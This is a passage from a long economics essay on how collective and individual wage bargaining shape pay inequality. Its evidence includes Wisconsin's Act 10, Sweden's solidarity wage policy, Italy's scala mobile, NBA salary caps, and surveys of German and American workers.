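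Biasi and Sarsons also tested whether teacher quality or coaching pay explained the gap. Women were slightly more effective teachers than men, judging by their pupils' test scores, so differences in quality cannot account for it. After the reform, pay rose with effectiveness for men but not for women. Accounting for extra pay for coaching sports teams, which men do more often, did not change the estimate.

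Outside offers may have mattered more. The gap was still 0.9% among teachers who never changed jobs, but it was widest in areas with many schools, where a teacher could more credibly threaten to leave. According to the published version, this threat and high demand for male teachers could have widened the gap. In terms of the Nash formula, men may have had better outside options as well as more bargaining power, and training women to negotiate would help only with bargaining power.

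### Rewards for better teachers

The best argument for individual pay in Wisconsin comes from Biasi's work on teacher quality. She measured quality by value-added, a teacher's estimated contribution to the growth in pupils' test scores. The state's records did not show who taught which class, so she used changes in a whole grade's results when teachers joined or left that grade. The resulting measure is noisy, but in New York City, where records did identify classes, Biasi found that it predicted the standard measure with almost no bias.

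In flexible-pay districts after 2011, teachers whose value-added was one standard deviation higher earned 0.5% more than others with the same experience and education. Among teachers with less than ten years' experience, the difference was 1.4%. Value-added had no clear relationship with pay in seniority-pay districts, or in either type of district before the reform. These premiums are small, but Wisconsin districts did not calculate value-added. They presumably rewarded qualities only loosely related to it, such as preparation and leadership, so the premiums for those qualities could have been larger.

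As one would expect, more effective teachers moved toward flexible pay and less effective ones moved away from it. Appleton, a flexible-pay district, is in the same commuting area as Oshkosh, which kept seniority pay. In 2010 a teacher with a master's degree and four years' experience earned between $46,500 and $49,000 in Appleton. After the reform the range was $44,000 to $68,000 there and $39,000 to $43,000 in Oshkosh. Four teachers moved from Oshkosh to Appleton in the four years before Act 10, and ten in the four years after. All ten had above-median value-added, and their pay rose by 16% on average. The five who moved the other way were all below the median and had no significant pay gain.

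These numbers are tiny, but the statewide pattern was similar. In a typical year, only about 0.3% of seniority-pay teachers moved to a flexible-pay district. Act 10 raised that chance by 0.34 percentage points more for teachers with above-median value-added than for the rest. Among teachers in flexible-pay districts, those above the median also became less likely than the others to leave the profession. Both estimates are only marginally significant in the working paper. Biasi's 2021 article, which used the expiry dates, reached the same conclusion about arrivals from other districts.

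Teachers who stayed also seem to have worked harder. In the five years after the reform, pupils' test scores in flexible-pay districts rose by 5% of a standard deviation relative to those in seniority-pay districts, according to Education Next. Both groups faced the same pension contributions and union restrictions, which makes it easier to attribute the difference to pay. But districts chose their own pay systems, and those that chose flexible pay had fewer disadvantaged pupils before 2011, were more often suburban and had higher property values. Before the reform, though, the two groups' results had moved in parallel, which is somewhat reassuring.

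The 5% is also a difference between two groups, one of which lost teachers to the other. If a teacher's move raises average quality by 2 points in Appleton and lowers it by 2 in Oshkosh, the difference grows by 4 but the state is no better off. Biasi's simulations in the working paper suggest that the workforce would improve much less if every district adopted pay for quality. Good teachers would then have little reason to move, and the gains would come from weak ones leaving. The simulations leave out any increase in teachers' effort, which could benefit pupils in every district.

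*Equilibrium in the Market for Public School Teachers* (Biasi, Fu and Stromme, 2021) estimates that giving districts control over pay would match teachers to districts more efficiently but increase educational inequality. A poor district may be unable to afford the extra pay that a sought-after teacher can get elsewhere. In the model, bonuses that favoured districts with more low-achieving pupils could improve both efficiency and equality. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Performance pay* (2021), Biasi advised caution about using flexible pay without such corrections.

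It is also unclear how much of the benefit required individual bargaining. A union and a district could in principle agree on a pay schedule that rewards performance, and some flexible-pay districts set pay by formula without negotiation. Individual bargaining can also fail to reward the best teachers. Biasi cites research finding that a switch to individual wage bargaining in Swedish public schools did not make teachers' pay vary with their quality and had no effect on pupils' results.

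### Why districts went back to schedules

Most of these studies follow teachers only to 2015 or 2016. Kimball, Milanowski and colleagues (2025), in *Teacher Compensation Practices When Collective Bargaining Disappears*, returned to districts that had made large changes to teachers' pay after Act 10 and obtained information on 24 of them. The researchers had originally picked these districts because they were known for reform, so the sample is not representative of the state.

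In 2015, 12 of the 24 districts used career ladders, six awarded points that teachers had to collect for a rise, and only four used a modified version of steps and lanes. By 2024, 15 had steps and lanes. The number of districts that negotiated pay individually for hard-to-fill posts had fallen from 17 to eight, although there was no information for four. Almost every district that had used performance ratings to set the size of rises, promotions or bonuses had stopped.

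No union had the legal power to force this. Administrators told Kimball and colleagues that principals disliked telling teachers they were not top performers, and that some principals gave everyone the highest rating. Teachers considered the pay differences unfair and resented competing with each other for a fixed sum. Point systems were time-consuming to run and favoured teachers without young children or elderly parents to look after. One administrator said that "individual negotiation was leading to outliers that then we'd have to raise everybody".

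Districts also faced legal risk. After a federal agency sued one district for paying female special education teachers and a female psychologist less than their male colleagues, the district settled for $450,000 and raised the women's salaries. Several other districts mentioned the case as a reason to be careful.

Employers may therefore choose some of the equality in union pay scales even without a union, because it is simple to administer and avoids resentment. This weakens the assumption that pay would become much more unequal wherever a union lost its influence. However, Wisconsin's administrators and teachers had worked with salary schedules for decades, and superintendents often abandoned the new systems when the person who had introduced them left. In some regions, teachers' associations also remained strong enough to hasten the return to schedules. An employer without this history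 might not adopt a schedule on its own.

The districts brought back salary schedules with fewer lanes than before, and most continued to pay more to recruit teachers in shortage subjects, often by giving them more credit for experience elsewhere. This resembles the European combination of a common scale with some room for individual deals above it, except that the employer alone decides how much room to allow.

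### Looser agreements in Denmark and Portugal

Act 10 weakened unions and changed how districts set pay at the same time. In Denmark, wage setting became more decentralised while unions remained strong, as sectoral agreements fixed fewer actual wages and left more to negotiation within firms. In *Wage Dispersion and Decentralization of Wage Bargaining*, Dahl, le Maire and Munch (2013) followed Danish workers through this change. Jäger and colleagues report that the study found wages were more compressed under the more centralised system. Skills earned a higher return under decentralised bargaining, and workers with firm-level bargaining earned more on average than those with sector-level bargaining.

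Since these workers kept their unions, the loss of a representative cannot explain why their pay spread out. A firm-level negotiator can agree to pay scarce specialists more, while a sectoral negotiator has to find terms that suit hundreds of firms. But Danish employers and unions chose when to decentralise, and may have done so first where demand for skilled workers was growing. Following the same workers over time controls for lasting differences in ability, but not for a rise in what employers will pay for that ability. The Danish reform is therefore weaker causal evidence than the expiry dates in Wisconsin, though it better isolates the effect of the level of bargaining.

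Until 2011, the Portuguese government almost automatically extended sectoral agreements to firms that had not signed them. A new government suspended this practice in June 2011, during the sovereign debt crisis. Applications for extension took months to process, so an agreement signed early in the year might be extended while a similar one signed slightly later was not. Hijzen and Martins (2016), in *No Extension without Representation?*, compared agreements on either side of this cut-off. Negotiators could not have foreseen the suspension when they signed, so whether an agreement near the cut-off was extended was close to random.

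Extensions compressed wages at the bottom and reduced employment, results that Jäger and colleagues also cite. The fall in employment was concentrated in firms outside the employers' associations. Those firms had no part in negotiating the wages they had to pay, and the associations may have represented larger or more productive firms that could afford them. Some of the compression may therefore reflect the loss of the lowest-paid jobs rather than higher pay for the people in them.

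Portugal was in a deep recession, when firms have difficulty affording higher wages, so extensions might eliminate fewer jobs in better times. The suspension also left the unions' agreements with the signatory firms in place, so it measures the effect of imposing a collective agreement on outsiders, not whether workers who choose to bargain together gain or lose.

### Union elections with narrow results

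American union elections provide another kind of natural experiment. A union needs more than half the votes to represent a workplace. If 100 people vote, it wins with 51 votes and loses with 50. Workplaces where the union barely won should be much like those where it barely lost, so later differences in pay probably come from unionisation. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It works as long as neither side can control the exact count, for example by challenging individual ballots when the result is close.

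DiNardo and Lee (2004), in *Economic Impacts of New Unionization on Private Sector Employers*, applied this method to elections in the 1980s and 1990s. They found little effect on business survival or employment, and almost none on average wages. Jäger and colleagues, by contrast, estimated the American coverage premium at over 20% from workers' characteristics. The difference suggests that selection could account for much of that premium.

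A union can compress pay even if its average effect on pay is near zero, because it can redistribute pay without raising the total. In *Why Unions Still Matter* (2012), Brigham Frandsen used close elections to study the distribution of earnings and found that narrow union victories compressed it but had little effect on the average.

Frandsen's *The Surprising Impacts of Unionization* (2021), which linked election results to records of individual workers, complicates this finding. Average earnings fell after narrow union victories, mainly because older and better-paid workers left while younger ones stayed or joined. So part of the compression within a workplace can come from changes in who works there, without any pay cuts. The departures also fit the argument that workers with good alternatives leave when a union flattens pay, although some might have left because they expected conflict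 or thought the business would shrink.

The effects of narrow victories might be small for several reasons. Winning an election obliges the employer to bargain but not to agree, and some unions never get a contract. A union that half the workforce opposed also has little chance of organising an effective strike. Employers that narrowly defeat a union may also raise pay to prevent another vote. Suppose a first contract raises pay by 8%, half of the unions that narrowly win obtain one, and employers that narrowly defeat a union raise pay by 2%. The measured effect of a union victory would then be 2%, a quarter of the effect of a contract.

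Unlike Act 10, a close election changes the union's status without also cutting budgets or pensions. But where the union lost, many workers probably took whatever wage the employer posted, as most American employees do, so these elections do not compare collective bargaining with individual bargaining.

The results apply to unions with about half the vote in elections at single workplaces. A union with 85% support can threaten a strike that would shut the plant, but it wins by too wide a margin for these results to cover it. The small effects that DiNardo and Lee found are therefore compatible with Farber and colleagues' evidence that unions reduced inequality when they organised giant employers half a century earlier.

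## Case histories: Sweden, Italy and professional basketball

Most studies of reforms and union elections follow pay for only a few years. Highly paid workers may take longer to react when a group narrows pay differences, since they have to find another employer, change their union's policy or wait for a contract to run out. In Sweden, Italy and American professional basketball, unions and employers agreed on rules that narrowed pay differences, and the records are long enough to show what happened next.

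### Sweden's solidarity wage policy

From 1956 to 1983, pay rises for most Swedish manual workers started from national deals between LO, the confederation of their unions, and SAF, the employers' federation. Negotiators in each industry and then each plant adapted the deals. LO used these deals to pursue what it called a solidarity wage policy. *The Swedish Wage Structure* (Edin and Holmlund, 1995) traces the policy's take-off to 1936, when the metalworkers' union proposed it to LO's congress. The LO economists Gösta Rehn and Rudolf Meidner later gave it an economic rationale.

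Rehn and Meidner's principle was equal pay for equal work, whatever the employer could afford, which in effect meant a standard rate for each kind of job across the whole economy. Suppose each worker produces 120 at a strong firm and 90 at a weak one, and separate negotiations would lead to wages of 100 and 80. With a common wage of 92, the weak firm loses 2 per worker and has to modernise or close. The strong firm saves 8 per worker and can use the money to expand. If the weak firm's workers move there, each produces 120 instead of 90 and earns 92 instead of 80. Rehn and Meidner knew that some would lose their jobs first, so they wanted the government to help people retrain and move.

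In this example the policy leaves the strong firm's existing workers worse off, because they could have got 8 more on their own. Their employer gains, which helps to explain why SAF was willing to take part. SAF pressed for the first national talks in 1952, hoping to stop unions from trying to outdo each other's settlements, while LO joined reluctantly. Historians disagree about how much SAF's pressure mattered. *Origins of the Swedish Wage Bargaining Model*, which draws on union papers from 1939 to 1959, argues that recent accounts exaggerate the employers' role.

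The policy later became more radical. Edin and Topel (1997), in *Wage Policy and Restructuring*, cite research by Douglas Hibbs that dates the change to around 1969, when LO moved from "equal pay for equal work" to "equal pay". National agreements gave everyone the same rise in öre, the Swedish equivalent of cents, and reserved extra money for the low-paid. This egalitarian division was the default, and an industry could divide the money differently only if its union and employers both agreed.

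Pay differences in Sweden narrowed. Edin and Holmlund report that the standard deviation of log hourly pay fell from 0.46 in 1968 to 0.31 in 1981. Among men, the ratio of the 90th percentile wage to the 10th fell from 2.6 in 1968 to 2.0 in 1984. The upper and lower halves of the distribution contributed about equally to this fall. In the United States, the same ratio was about 2.9 in 1970 and later rose to about 4.1.

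It is less clear how much of this the unions caused. Molinder, in *Wage differentials, economic restructuring and the solidaristic wage policy in Sweden*, found that inequality was stable until the late 1960s, so national bargaining seems to have had little effect on the spread of pay in its first decade. The timing of the later fall in inequality fits the more radical policy that followed better. But pay differences also narrowed in other countries during the 1970s, and Sweden was producing many more graduates, which would have lowered their relative pay anyway. In 1968, people with 16 years of schooling earned 82% more than people with 12 years, but by 1981 they earned 22% more. Edin and Holmlund attribute the fall mainly to the supply of graduates. Edin and Topel object that this explanation works only if Swedish employers could substitute other workers for graduates about twice as easily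 as American employers could. Supply and union policy probably both contributed.

In *Wage Dispersion and Productive Efficiency*, Hibbs and Locking (2000) found that smaller pay gaps between Swedish industries went with higher output and productivity growth, as Rehn and Meidner had predicted. They found no sign that smaller gaps within workplaces or industries raised productivity by improving morale. These results support the original policy better than the later one, but they are weak evidence because they come from one country, where other changes in the same years could have produced the same pattern. The economist Per Lundborg found that growing pay differences within professions contributed considerably to Sweden's strong economic performance in the late 1990s. The two results could both be right if the earlier gaps between industries mostly reflected firms' profits and the later differences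 within professions rewarded skill.

### How the Swedish compression ended

Better-paid workers recovered some of their losses long before the national system broke down. Local negotiators could add to the nationally agreed rises, and these additions, known as wage drift, made up nearly half of all wage growth. Edin and Topel cite evidence that between 1972 and 1982 workers in the upper half of the manual pay distribution gained more from drift than from the national rises.

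Young people also responded to the falling return to education. The share of men aged 20 to 24 in education dropped by almost half between 1968 and 1981. Edin and Holmlund argue that the resulting slowdown in the supply of graduates helped push graduates' relative pay up again in the late 1980s. Wage compression therefore weakened itself over time, even without a revolt by workers who were already well paid.

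In 1983 the engineering employers, whose members included Volvo and Saab, left national bargaining and signed a separate agreement with the metalworkers' union, which had proposed the solidarity policy in 1936. The employers complained that the national deals underpaid skilled workers and made them hard to recruit. SAF and LO reached a few more national deals, but *Wage Determination and Employment in Sweden* dates the last one to 1987 and notes that it had little effect. SAF closed its bargaining unit in 1990.

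Individual skilled workers could hardly have left in the same way, because unions represented most of the workforce and a new employer would usually have been under the same national deal. They needed their union and employers to leave together. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, skilled workers leave individually for a non-union industry.

The standard deviation of log pay rose by about 17% between 1984 and 1991, reversing roughly a third of the earlier fall. Most of the increase came by 1986, soon after the breakaway. Nordström Skans, Edin and Holmlund found in *Wage Dispersion between and within Plants* that growing differences between workplaces accounted for the entire rise in wage dispersion from 1985 to 2000. Rehn and Meidner had originally targeted such differences, but they would not have objected if the cause was skilled workers becoming more concentrated in certain workplaces.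 The data cannot fully separate this sorting from a return to pay based on firms' profits.

Sweden's best-paid workers clearly lost relative to others. It is harder to establish whether they earned less than they would have in a decentralised system, because no comparable group of Swedes bargained separately. The employers' difficulty in recruiting suggests that at least some skilled workers did earn less.

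### Italy's sliding scale

Italy's sliding scale, or *scala mobile*, protected pay from inflation and compressed it as a side effect. After a national agreement between unions and employers changed the scale in 1975, every employee's base pay rose by the same sum of money each quarter (Leonardi, Pellizzari and Tabasso, *Wage Compression Within the Firm*).

Suppose one worker earns 500 a month and another earns 1,500. Prices rise by 15% a year, and each worker gets a flat increase just large enough to keep the average wage of 1,000 in line with prices. In the first year the increase is 150, which is 30% for the first worker and 10% for the second.

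| | Lower-paid worker | Higher-paid worker | Ratio | Lower pay at starting prices | Higher pay at starting prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 500 | 1,500 | 3.00 | 500 | 1,500 |
| After 1 year at 15% inflation | 650 | 1,650 | 2.54 | 565 | 1,435 |
| After 5 years at 15% inflation | 1,511 | 2,511 | 1.66 | 751 | 1,249 |
| After 5 years at 5% inflation | 776 | 1,776 | 2.29 | 608 | 1,392 |

The nominal gap stays at 1,000, but that sum buys less each year. After five years of 15% inflation, the better-paid worker has lost 17% of her purchasing power, even though her pay rose every year. At 5% inflation she would have lost 7%. Compression therefore depended heavily on inflation, which the negotiators did not control. A Swedish union that wanted to slow compression could ask for a different settlement the next time, but the Italian rule kept compressing pay until somebody changed it or employers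 gave better-paid workers extra.

In *Can the Scala Mobile Explain the Fall and Rise of Earnings Inequality*, Manacorda (2004) used household surveys from 1977 to 1993 to study these effects. Earnings inequality first fell and then rose from the mid-1980s, while the scale's potential to equalise pay declined. Manacorda argues that inequality rose in response to the earlier compression. A weaker sliding scale alone cannot explain the rise, because even a small flat pay increase narrows relative pay gaps. Other pay increases must have favoured the better paid by enough to outweigh that narrowing.

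Leonardi and colleagues found that skilled workers at firms with many unskilled colleagues got smaller rises and tended to move to firms that employed more skilled people. Suppose the scale forces a firm of 100 people to pay each unskilled worker 10 more than it otherwise would. With 80 unskilled workers, the extra cost is 800, and to recover it the firm would have to pay each of its 20 skilled workers 40 less. With 20 unskilled workers, the cost is 200, or 2.50 for each of the 80 skilled workers. Although nobody could opt out of the scale, a skilled worker could therefore avoid most of its cost by changing employer.

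Leonardi and colleagues compare the scale to a rising minimum wage. Their evidence suggests that skilled workers bore part of its cost, although a minimum wage can in principle come out of profits. It also suggests that compressing pay within firms can lead skilled and unskilled workers to work at different firms, which makes average pay differ more between firms.

The government, unions and employers ended the scale in 1992. Inequality in annual earnings kept growing afterwards, but this is poor evidence of what abolition did. Hoffmann, Malacrino and Pistaferri (2022), in *Earnings dynamics and labor market reforms*, studied social security records from 1985 to 2016 and found that the spread of part-time work explained much of the increase. Someone who works half the hours at the same hourly wage earns half as much in a year. *The increase in earnings inequality in Italy*, which covers 1990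 to 2021, also attributes the rise to differences in how much people worked.

Pay rates may still have diverged between industries. Rodríguez Mora and Tealdi (2022) found that most of the rise in both earnings and wage inequality between 1985 and 2018 was between firms, mainly because pay diverged between firms in different industries. Sweden's pattern was similar, but neither country's experience shows how much pay would have diverged under its old rule.

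### Maximum salaries in basketball

The National Basketball Association (NBA) combines collective and individual bargaining. The players' union and the team owners agree on general rules, and each player's agent then negotiates a salary with a team. Before 1999, the rules capped a team's total payroll but not individual salaries, and a team could exceed the cap to keep its own players. In 1997–98, the Chicago Bulls paid Michael Jordan $33 million, when the cap for a whole team was $26.9 million.

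*Labor relations in basketball* (Staudohar, 1999) reports that the nine best-paid players received 15% of the players' revenue that season and a fifth of players earned the minimum. The mean salary was $2.6 million and the median about $1.4 million. In July 1998 the owners locked the players out to contain costs. The dispute lasted about 200 days and cost the players some $500 million in salary.

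The settlement introduced the first limits on individual salaries in any major sport. The maximum was $9 million for players with up to five years in the league, $11 million for those with six to nine, and $14 million for those with ten or more. The minimum rose from $242,000 to $287,500 for new players and from $272,500 to $1 million for those with at least ten years in the league. Stars who already earned more than the new maximum could keep their salaries. Players approved the deal by 179 votes to 5, though fewer than half of the roughly 410 voted.

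Hill and Groothuis (2001), in *The New NBA Collective Bargaining Agreement, the Median Voter Model*, explain the agreement as redistribution from superstars to the median voter. They compared Lorenz curves, which show the share of total pay that goes to the lowest-paid 10%, 20% and so on. In the first two years, all players below the median salary gained, and those closest to the median gained most.

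The median voter helps explain why players ratified the limits, but is less useful for explaining their origin. Staudohar describes the individual maximum as the owners' biggest win in a dispute where they had the stronger position. Both sides wanted higher minimums, but the owners also wanted to stop themselves from bidding ever larger sums for stars. New players, who had no vote before joining, did less well. *The NBA's Maximum Player Salary and the Distribution of Player Rents* (Hastings and Stephenson, 2015) found that the agreement's rules on first contracts reduced pay early in players' careers.

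### What the stars lost

Cox and Hill published salaries from the seasons before and after the agreement, which give the following comparison.

| | 1997–98 | 2000–01 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest salary | $33.1 million | $19.6 million |
| 20th-highest salary | $7.0 million | $11.0 million |
| Top 20 salaries combined | $234 million | $281 million |
| Share of players earning less than about $2 million | 60% | 44% |

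The top 20 players together earned more after the agreement, and the 20th-highest salary was much higher. The fall in the highest salary is weak evidence of a loss, because Jordan had retired and the second-highest salary in 1997–98 was $20.5 million. Several stars also still had old contracts that paid more than the new maximum. The share of players earning less than $2 million fell partly because pay was growing quickly across the league.

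Later comparisons with better controls show the redistribution more clearly. Hastings and Stephenson compared 1997–98 with 2003–04, adjusting for each player's performance. Pay rose sharply for the second-highest-paid player on each team and somewhat less for the third. Much of the money that stars could no longer receive therefore went to players who were already well paid.

Kaplan (2024), in *Leveling the playing field*, used ticket prices to estimate what players would earn without maximum and minimum contracts. The most talented received between 2.8% and 56.9% of that amount. New Hampshire Public Radio's *At $17.5 Million A Year, LeBron James Is Underpaid* (2013) quotes an economist who thought James was worth far more than his salary. If that salary was 56.9% of what he could have earned, he lost about $13 million a year. If it was 2.8%, he could have earned $625 million, which is hard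 to believe. The low figures may come from young stars on cheap first contracts. But even at the top of Kaplan's range, a star loses 43% of his expected salary, so basketball is a much clearer case of absolute losses than Sweden.

Vohra (2023), in *Losing money to make money*, argues that star players may gain something in return for a limit on their salaries. In Vohra's model, a deal needs the approval of a majority of players, and players with less savings are more eager to settle. If ordinary players earned the minimum regardless of how much the union won, they would gain nothing by holding out, and the league could offer the players as little as possible. A limit on star salaries gives ordinary players a larger share of total pay and more savings to live on during a lockout. Under some conditions, including long careers for stars, everyone ends up better off.

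The argument is plausible for a modest limit. It is much less convincing if the limit takes 43% of a star's pay, because the players' total pay would have to rise by about three-quarters to make up the star's loss. The players' share of league revenue has fallen since the lockout, from 55% to 50%. Vohra replies that it would have fallen further without the limits, which may be true but cannot be observed.

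In 1995, before the limits existed, some players tried to dissolve the union so that they could sue the league under competition law. Agents who thought a proposed agreement would hold down salaries had encouraged them. The league improved its offer, and the players voted decisively to keep the union. During the later lockout, players discussed forming a new league, but the existing league had commitments from the stadiums, and a star who disliked the maximum had no comparable employer.

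Strazicich, Groothuis and Ungureanu (2024), in *A Rising Tide Raises all Boats*, followed 33 years of NBA salaries and found that pay inequality nevertheless grew in the 1990s, fell briefly in the early 2000s and has risen again in recent years, particularly among the highest earners. Real salaries rose at all levels.

The design of the limit helps to explain this. Fenwick (2017), in *Conflicts of Interest and the NBA's Collective Bargaining Agreement*, describes maximum salaries of 25% to 35% of the team cap, depending on length of service. Suppose a team spends exactly its cap on 12 players. If one star gets 35%, the other 11 players average about 6% each, and the star earns about 6 times as much as they do. If two stars get 35% each, the other ten average 3%, and each star earns about 12 times as much as they do. Both teams comply with the limit. The league also created larger "supermax"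 contracts for some stars. Strantz (2019), in *The price of allegiance*, reports that Kawhi Leonard turned down one worth $221 million from his team and forced a trade.

### Exit and the length of compression

| | Who agreed the rule | How the best paid could avoid it | When pay narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | National union and employer confederations | Local rises, then a separate deal for their industry | Late 1960s to early 1980s |
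| Italy | National unions and employers | Rises on top of the scale, or a move to a firm with fewer unskilled workers | Late 1970s to mid-1980s |
| NBA | Players' union and team owners, with a vote by players | Almost no way to leave, but later exceptions for some stars | Early 2000s |

Pay compression lasted the shortest time in basketball, because the agreement limited only the highest salaries and let those limits grow with the league's revenue. Sweden's unions kept narrowing pay at every level for over a decade, even though an industry could leave. Exit alone therefore doesn't determine how long compression lasts, or basketball's would have lasted longest. The NBA's maximum individual salary has nevertheless lasted longer than Italy's system of equal absolute pay rises did, so stars can keep losing money under such a rule even while pay in the league grows more unequal.

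Employers mattered in all three cases. Swedish employers supported national bargaining while they expected it to restrain wages, and abandoned it when they could not recruit skilled workers. Basketball team owners, by contrast, save money from the maximum salary, and no rival team can offer a star more. Pay compression at the top is likely to last longer when employers share an interest in it and no outside employer can bid for the highest-paid workers.

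Three cases cannot establish this as a general rule. They are well known because the compression was large or the reaction dramatic, so they provide little evidence of how often highly paid workers revolt. A union that narrowed pay slightly for 50 years without losing anyone would attract much less research. The pay measures also differ. The Swedish figures are mostly hourly wages, many of the Italian figures are annual earnings, and the NBA figures are salaries for a few hundred men with extremely rare skills.

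## Surveys of individual wage bargaining

Economists have to survey employers and workers to find out who asked for more pay and what they got, because most people who bargain over their pay do so in private, and payroll records show only the result. Basketball is an exception, since the salaries that agents negotiate soon become public.

### How German firms bargain

In 2021 and 2022, Caldwell and colleagues asked senior staff, mostly personnel directors and chief executives, at 772 German firms how they set pay. They also invited 135,000 full-time workers, most of them at the same firms, to describe their own negotiations, and analysed replies from nearly 10,000. They took the workers' pay, occupations and previous employers from social security records.

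In the main question, firms reported the most a new recruit's pay could exceed what they would offer for that person's qualifications and fit alone. The possible answers ranged from no adjustment to more than 40%. Firms answered separately for several kinds of worker, and any answer above zero counted as bargaining with that group. A firm could therefore bargain with its managers but post wages for workers who had just finished an apprenticeship.

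| | New labour market entrants | Experienced non-managers | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that bargain | 55% | 85% | 95% |
| How far the typical firm can adjust pay | 3% | 7% | 13% |
| Expected gap between the highest and lowest final offers to ten similar candidates | 3% | 5% | 10% |

For the last row, firms imagined ten candidates with the same qualifications and fit but different salary expectations and offers from other companies. Firms evidently expect to use much of their flexibility, at least when candidates differ in these ways.

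The kind of worker was a better predictor of whether a firm would bargain than the firm's own characteristics were. Nearly all firms would pay extra in occupations where they struggled to fill vacancies. Larger, older or richer firms were no more likely than others to bargain with experienced staff, but firms with a collective agreement were less flexible. Half of the firms that posted wages for new entrants had such an agreement, compared with 35% of those that bargained with them.

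These pay differences are small compared with overall wage inequality. If offers follow a bell curve, a 5% gap between the highest and lowest of ten implies a standard deviation of about 1.6%, or a variance of log pay of about 0.0003. For managers, the 10% gap implies a variance of about 0.001. The variance of log wages in Germany is 0.21, so differences in bargaining between equally qualified people in the same job directly account for well under 1% of it. The effect could be larger over a career if the same people negotiate well at every job change, or if they use negotiation to get into better jobs.

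A worker can influence the outcome before the firm makes an offer. Among people who accepted a new job, 74% had first told the employer what pay they expected. In the survey of firms, 44% said that differences in first offers mattered at least as much as the haggling that followed. About a third of applicants asked for more after the first offer. They typically asked for an extra 3% and improved the offer by about 1.5%.

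Workers can also use an outside offer to bargain with their current employer. Only 9% of those who had received an outside offer in the previous six months moved to a new firm. Of the 91% who stayed, 13% had negotiated a rise. That is about 12% of everyone with an offer, so slightly more people gained by using an offer as leverage than by accepting one.

### Which workers get more

Caldwell and colleagues studied which workers bargain successfully by comparing people in the same occupation and workplace, since engineers may negotiate more than clerks simply because their employers allow it. They also adjusted for age, experience and education. The table shows differences in percentage points. The first column compares workers who thought a better job would be easy to get with those who thought it would be difficult, and the second compares workers who were willing to take risks with those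 who were not.

| | Good outside options | High risk tolerance | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for more than the first offer | +8.7 | +5.2 | −7.5 |
| Got more than the first offer | +6.7 | +7.5 | −6.8 |
| Asked for a rise in the past six months | +9.0 | +7.9 | −5.8 |
| Asked for a rise and got one | +7.7 | +8.5 | −6.4 |

The results on first offers come from only about 850 people who had recently changed jobs, and neither gender difference in them is statistically significant. The results on pay rises come from about 5,100 people and are much more reliable.

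Caldwell and colleagues conclude that outside options explain bargaining behaviour better than risk tolerance does. The table supports this only weakly. Workers with good options were more likely to ask, but workers willing to take risks succeeded about as often.

Women had worse outside options than men in the same job and were less willing to take risks. Accounting for both reduced the gender difference in bargaining by at most 15%. Women also did not seem to trade pay for other benefits, since they negotiated no more than men over things such as holidays or training.

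The survey also included an imaginary job advertisement with a salary range, so everyone had the same information about what the employer would pay. About 11% of respondents who named a figure asked for more than the top of the range, and women were 6 percentage points less likely than men to do so. Publishing pay ranges would therefore probably not be enough to make men and women ask for the same amount.

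At firms that bargained, recruits whose previous employer typically paid 10% more for the same kind of worker started on about 2.3% more than colleagues in the same job. Their advantage in current pay was about 0.5%. At firms that did not bargain, the advantage was 0.9% in starting pay and almost nothing in current pay.

The likely reason is that a recruit can stay in the old job, so someone who already earns a lot can hold out for more. German employers are not allowed to ask what applicants earn, but applicants can reveal much of it when they state their expectations. The smaller advantage at firms that did not bargain must have some other cause. For example, high-paying firms may employ people with better skills than the records show.

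People who tend to earn more than others wherever they work were also more likely to negotiate when they were hired, and they asked for more in the imaginary job application. Economists often treat the part of pay that follows a person from job to job as a measure of skill, but it probably also reflects a lasting tendency to bargain. The Canadian research described earlier found that this part of pay varied less in union jobs. Some of that reduction may have come from removing pay differences due to negotiation rather than ability.

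### The gender gap with and without bargaining

Women in the surveyed group earned 4% to 5% less than men in the same occupation and workplace if their firm bargained individually with workers like them, but there was no gap if it did not. Adjusting for hours worked hardly changed either result.

Women earned about 9% less than men at firms that bargained and 7% less at firms that did not, before Caldwell and colleagues restricted the comparison to people in the same occupation and workplace. Where pay was fixed, then, the whole gap came from men and women having different jobs or working in different places, so uniform pay for a job cannot close it.

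Firms that bargained did not pay more on average than firms that did not. If bargaining leaves the total wage bill unchanged, whatever good negotiators gain must come from their colleagues. Suppose half of a firm's technicians are women and a fixed scale would pay everyone 4,000 euros a month. If bargaining kept the wage bill the same but produced a 5% gender gap, men would get about 4,100 euros and women about 3,900. The equal averages do not prove that bargaining only redistributes pay, because firms that choose to bargain might have paid less, or more, under a fixed scale.

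The link between bargaining and the gender gap does not prove causation either. Firms that bargain are less likely to have a collective agreement or be headquartered in eastern Germany, and their managers may also differ in ways that affect women's pay. Official occupation codes are broad, so some men and women who seem to have the same job may do different work. The survey of workers also had a response rate of only about 11%.

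The result could also be due to chance. The estimate for firms without bargaining comes from workers at only 32 firms, and it is compatible with women there earning from 5% less to 7% more than men. The difference in the gender gap between the two kinds of firm narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. In their 2026 article, Caldwell and colleagues put that difference at 3 percentage points.

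Wisconsin's staggered reform provides better evidence of cause than surveys do, and the pay gap that opened among teachers there was only about 1%. Bargaining may matter more in private firms, where employers have more freedom to set pay. In experiments with AI negotiators, researchers can give one of two otherwise identical people a better negotiator, which they cannot do in a survey.

### Which American workers bargain

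Hall and Krueger used their American survey to estimate how likely different people were to have bargained when they took their jobs. Their reference worker was a 40-year-old man, neither Black nor Latino, who had finished high school but not gone to college, worked full-time for a private employer and did not belong to a union.

| Worker | Chance of having bargained |
|---|---|
| Reference worker | 33% |
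| The same, but a woman | 25% |
| The same, but with professional training | 60% |
| The same, but part-time | 18% |
| The same, but in a government job | 16% |
| The same, but a union member | 14% |
| Union member in physical, repetitive work | 6% |
| Knowledge worker | 87% |

The knowledge worker in the last row has a postgraduate education and a job that involves solving problems, using advanced mathematics and reading long documents. Union members rarely bargain for themselves because their union has usually bargained for them already. The estimates for Black and Latino workers, about 45%, were higher than for the reference worker, but their margins of error are wide, and bargaining more often does not necessarily mean getting more.

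Workers in this survey were also more likely to bargain when they had an outside option. About 40% could have kept their previous job when they took the new one. For someone who otherwise resembled the reference worker, the chance of having bargained was 46% if they could have kept the old job and 24% if they could not. For people with professional training, the figures were 85% and 43%. Someone who is out of work is in a weaker position and may reasonably decide not to risk losing the offer by bargaining.

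People who had bargained earned more than similar people who had not, and their pay also varied more. This is consistent with the German finding that firms which bargain pay no more on average, because individuals can gain from negotiating while their colleagues earn less. But employers may bargain mainly with the people they most want to hire, who would have earned more anyway.

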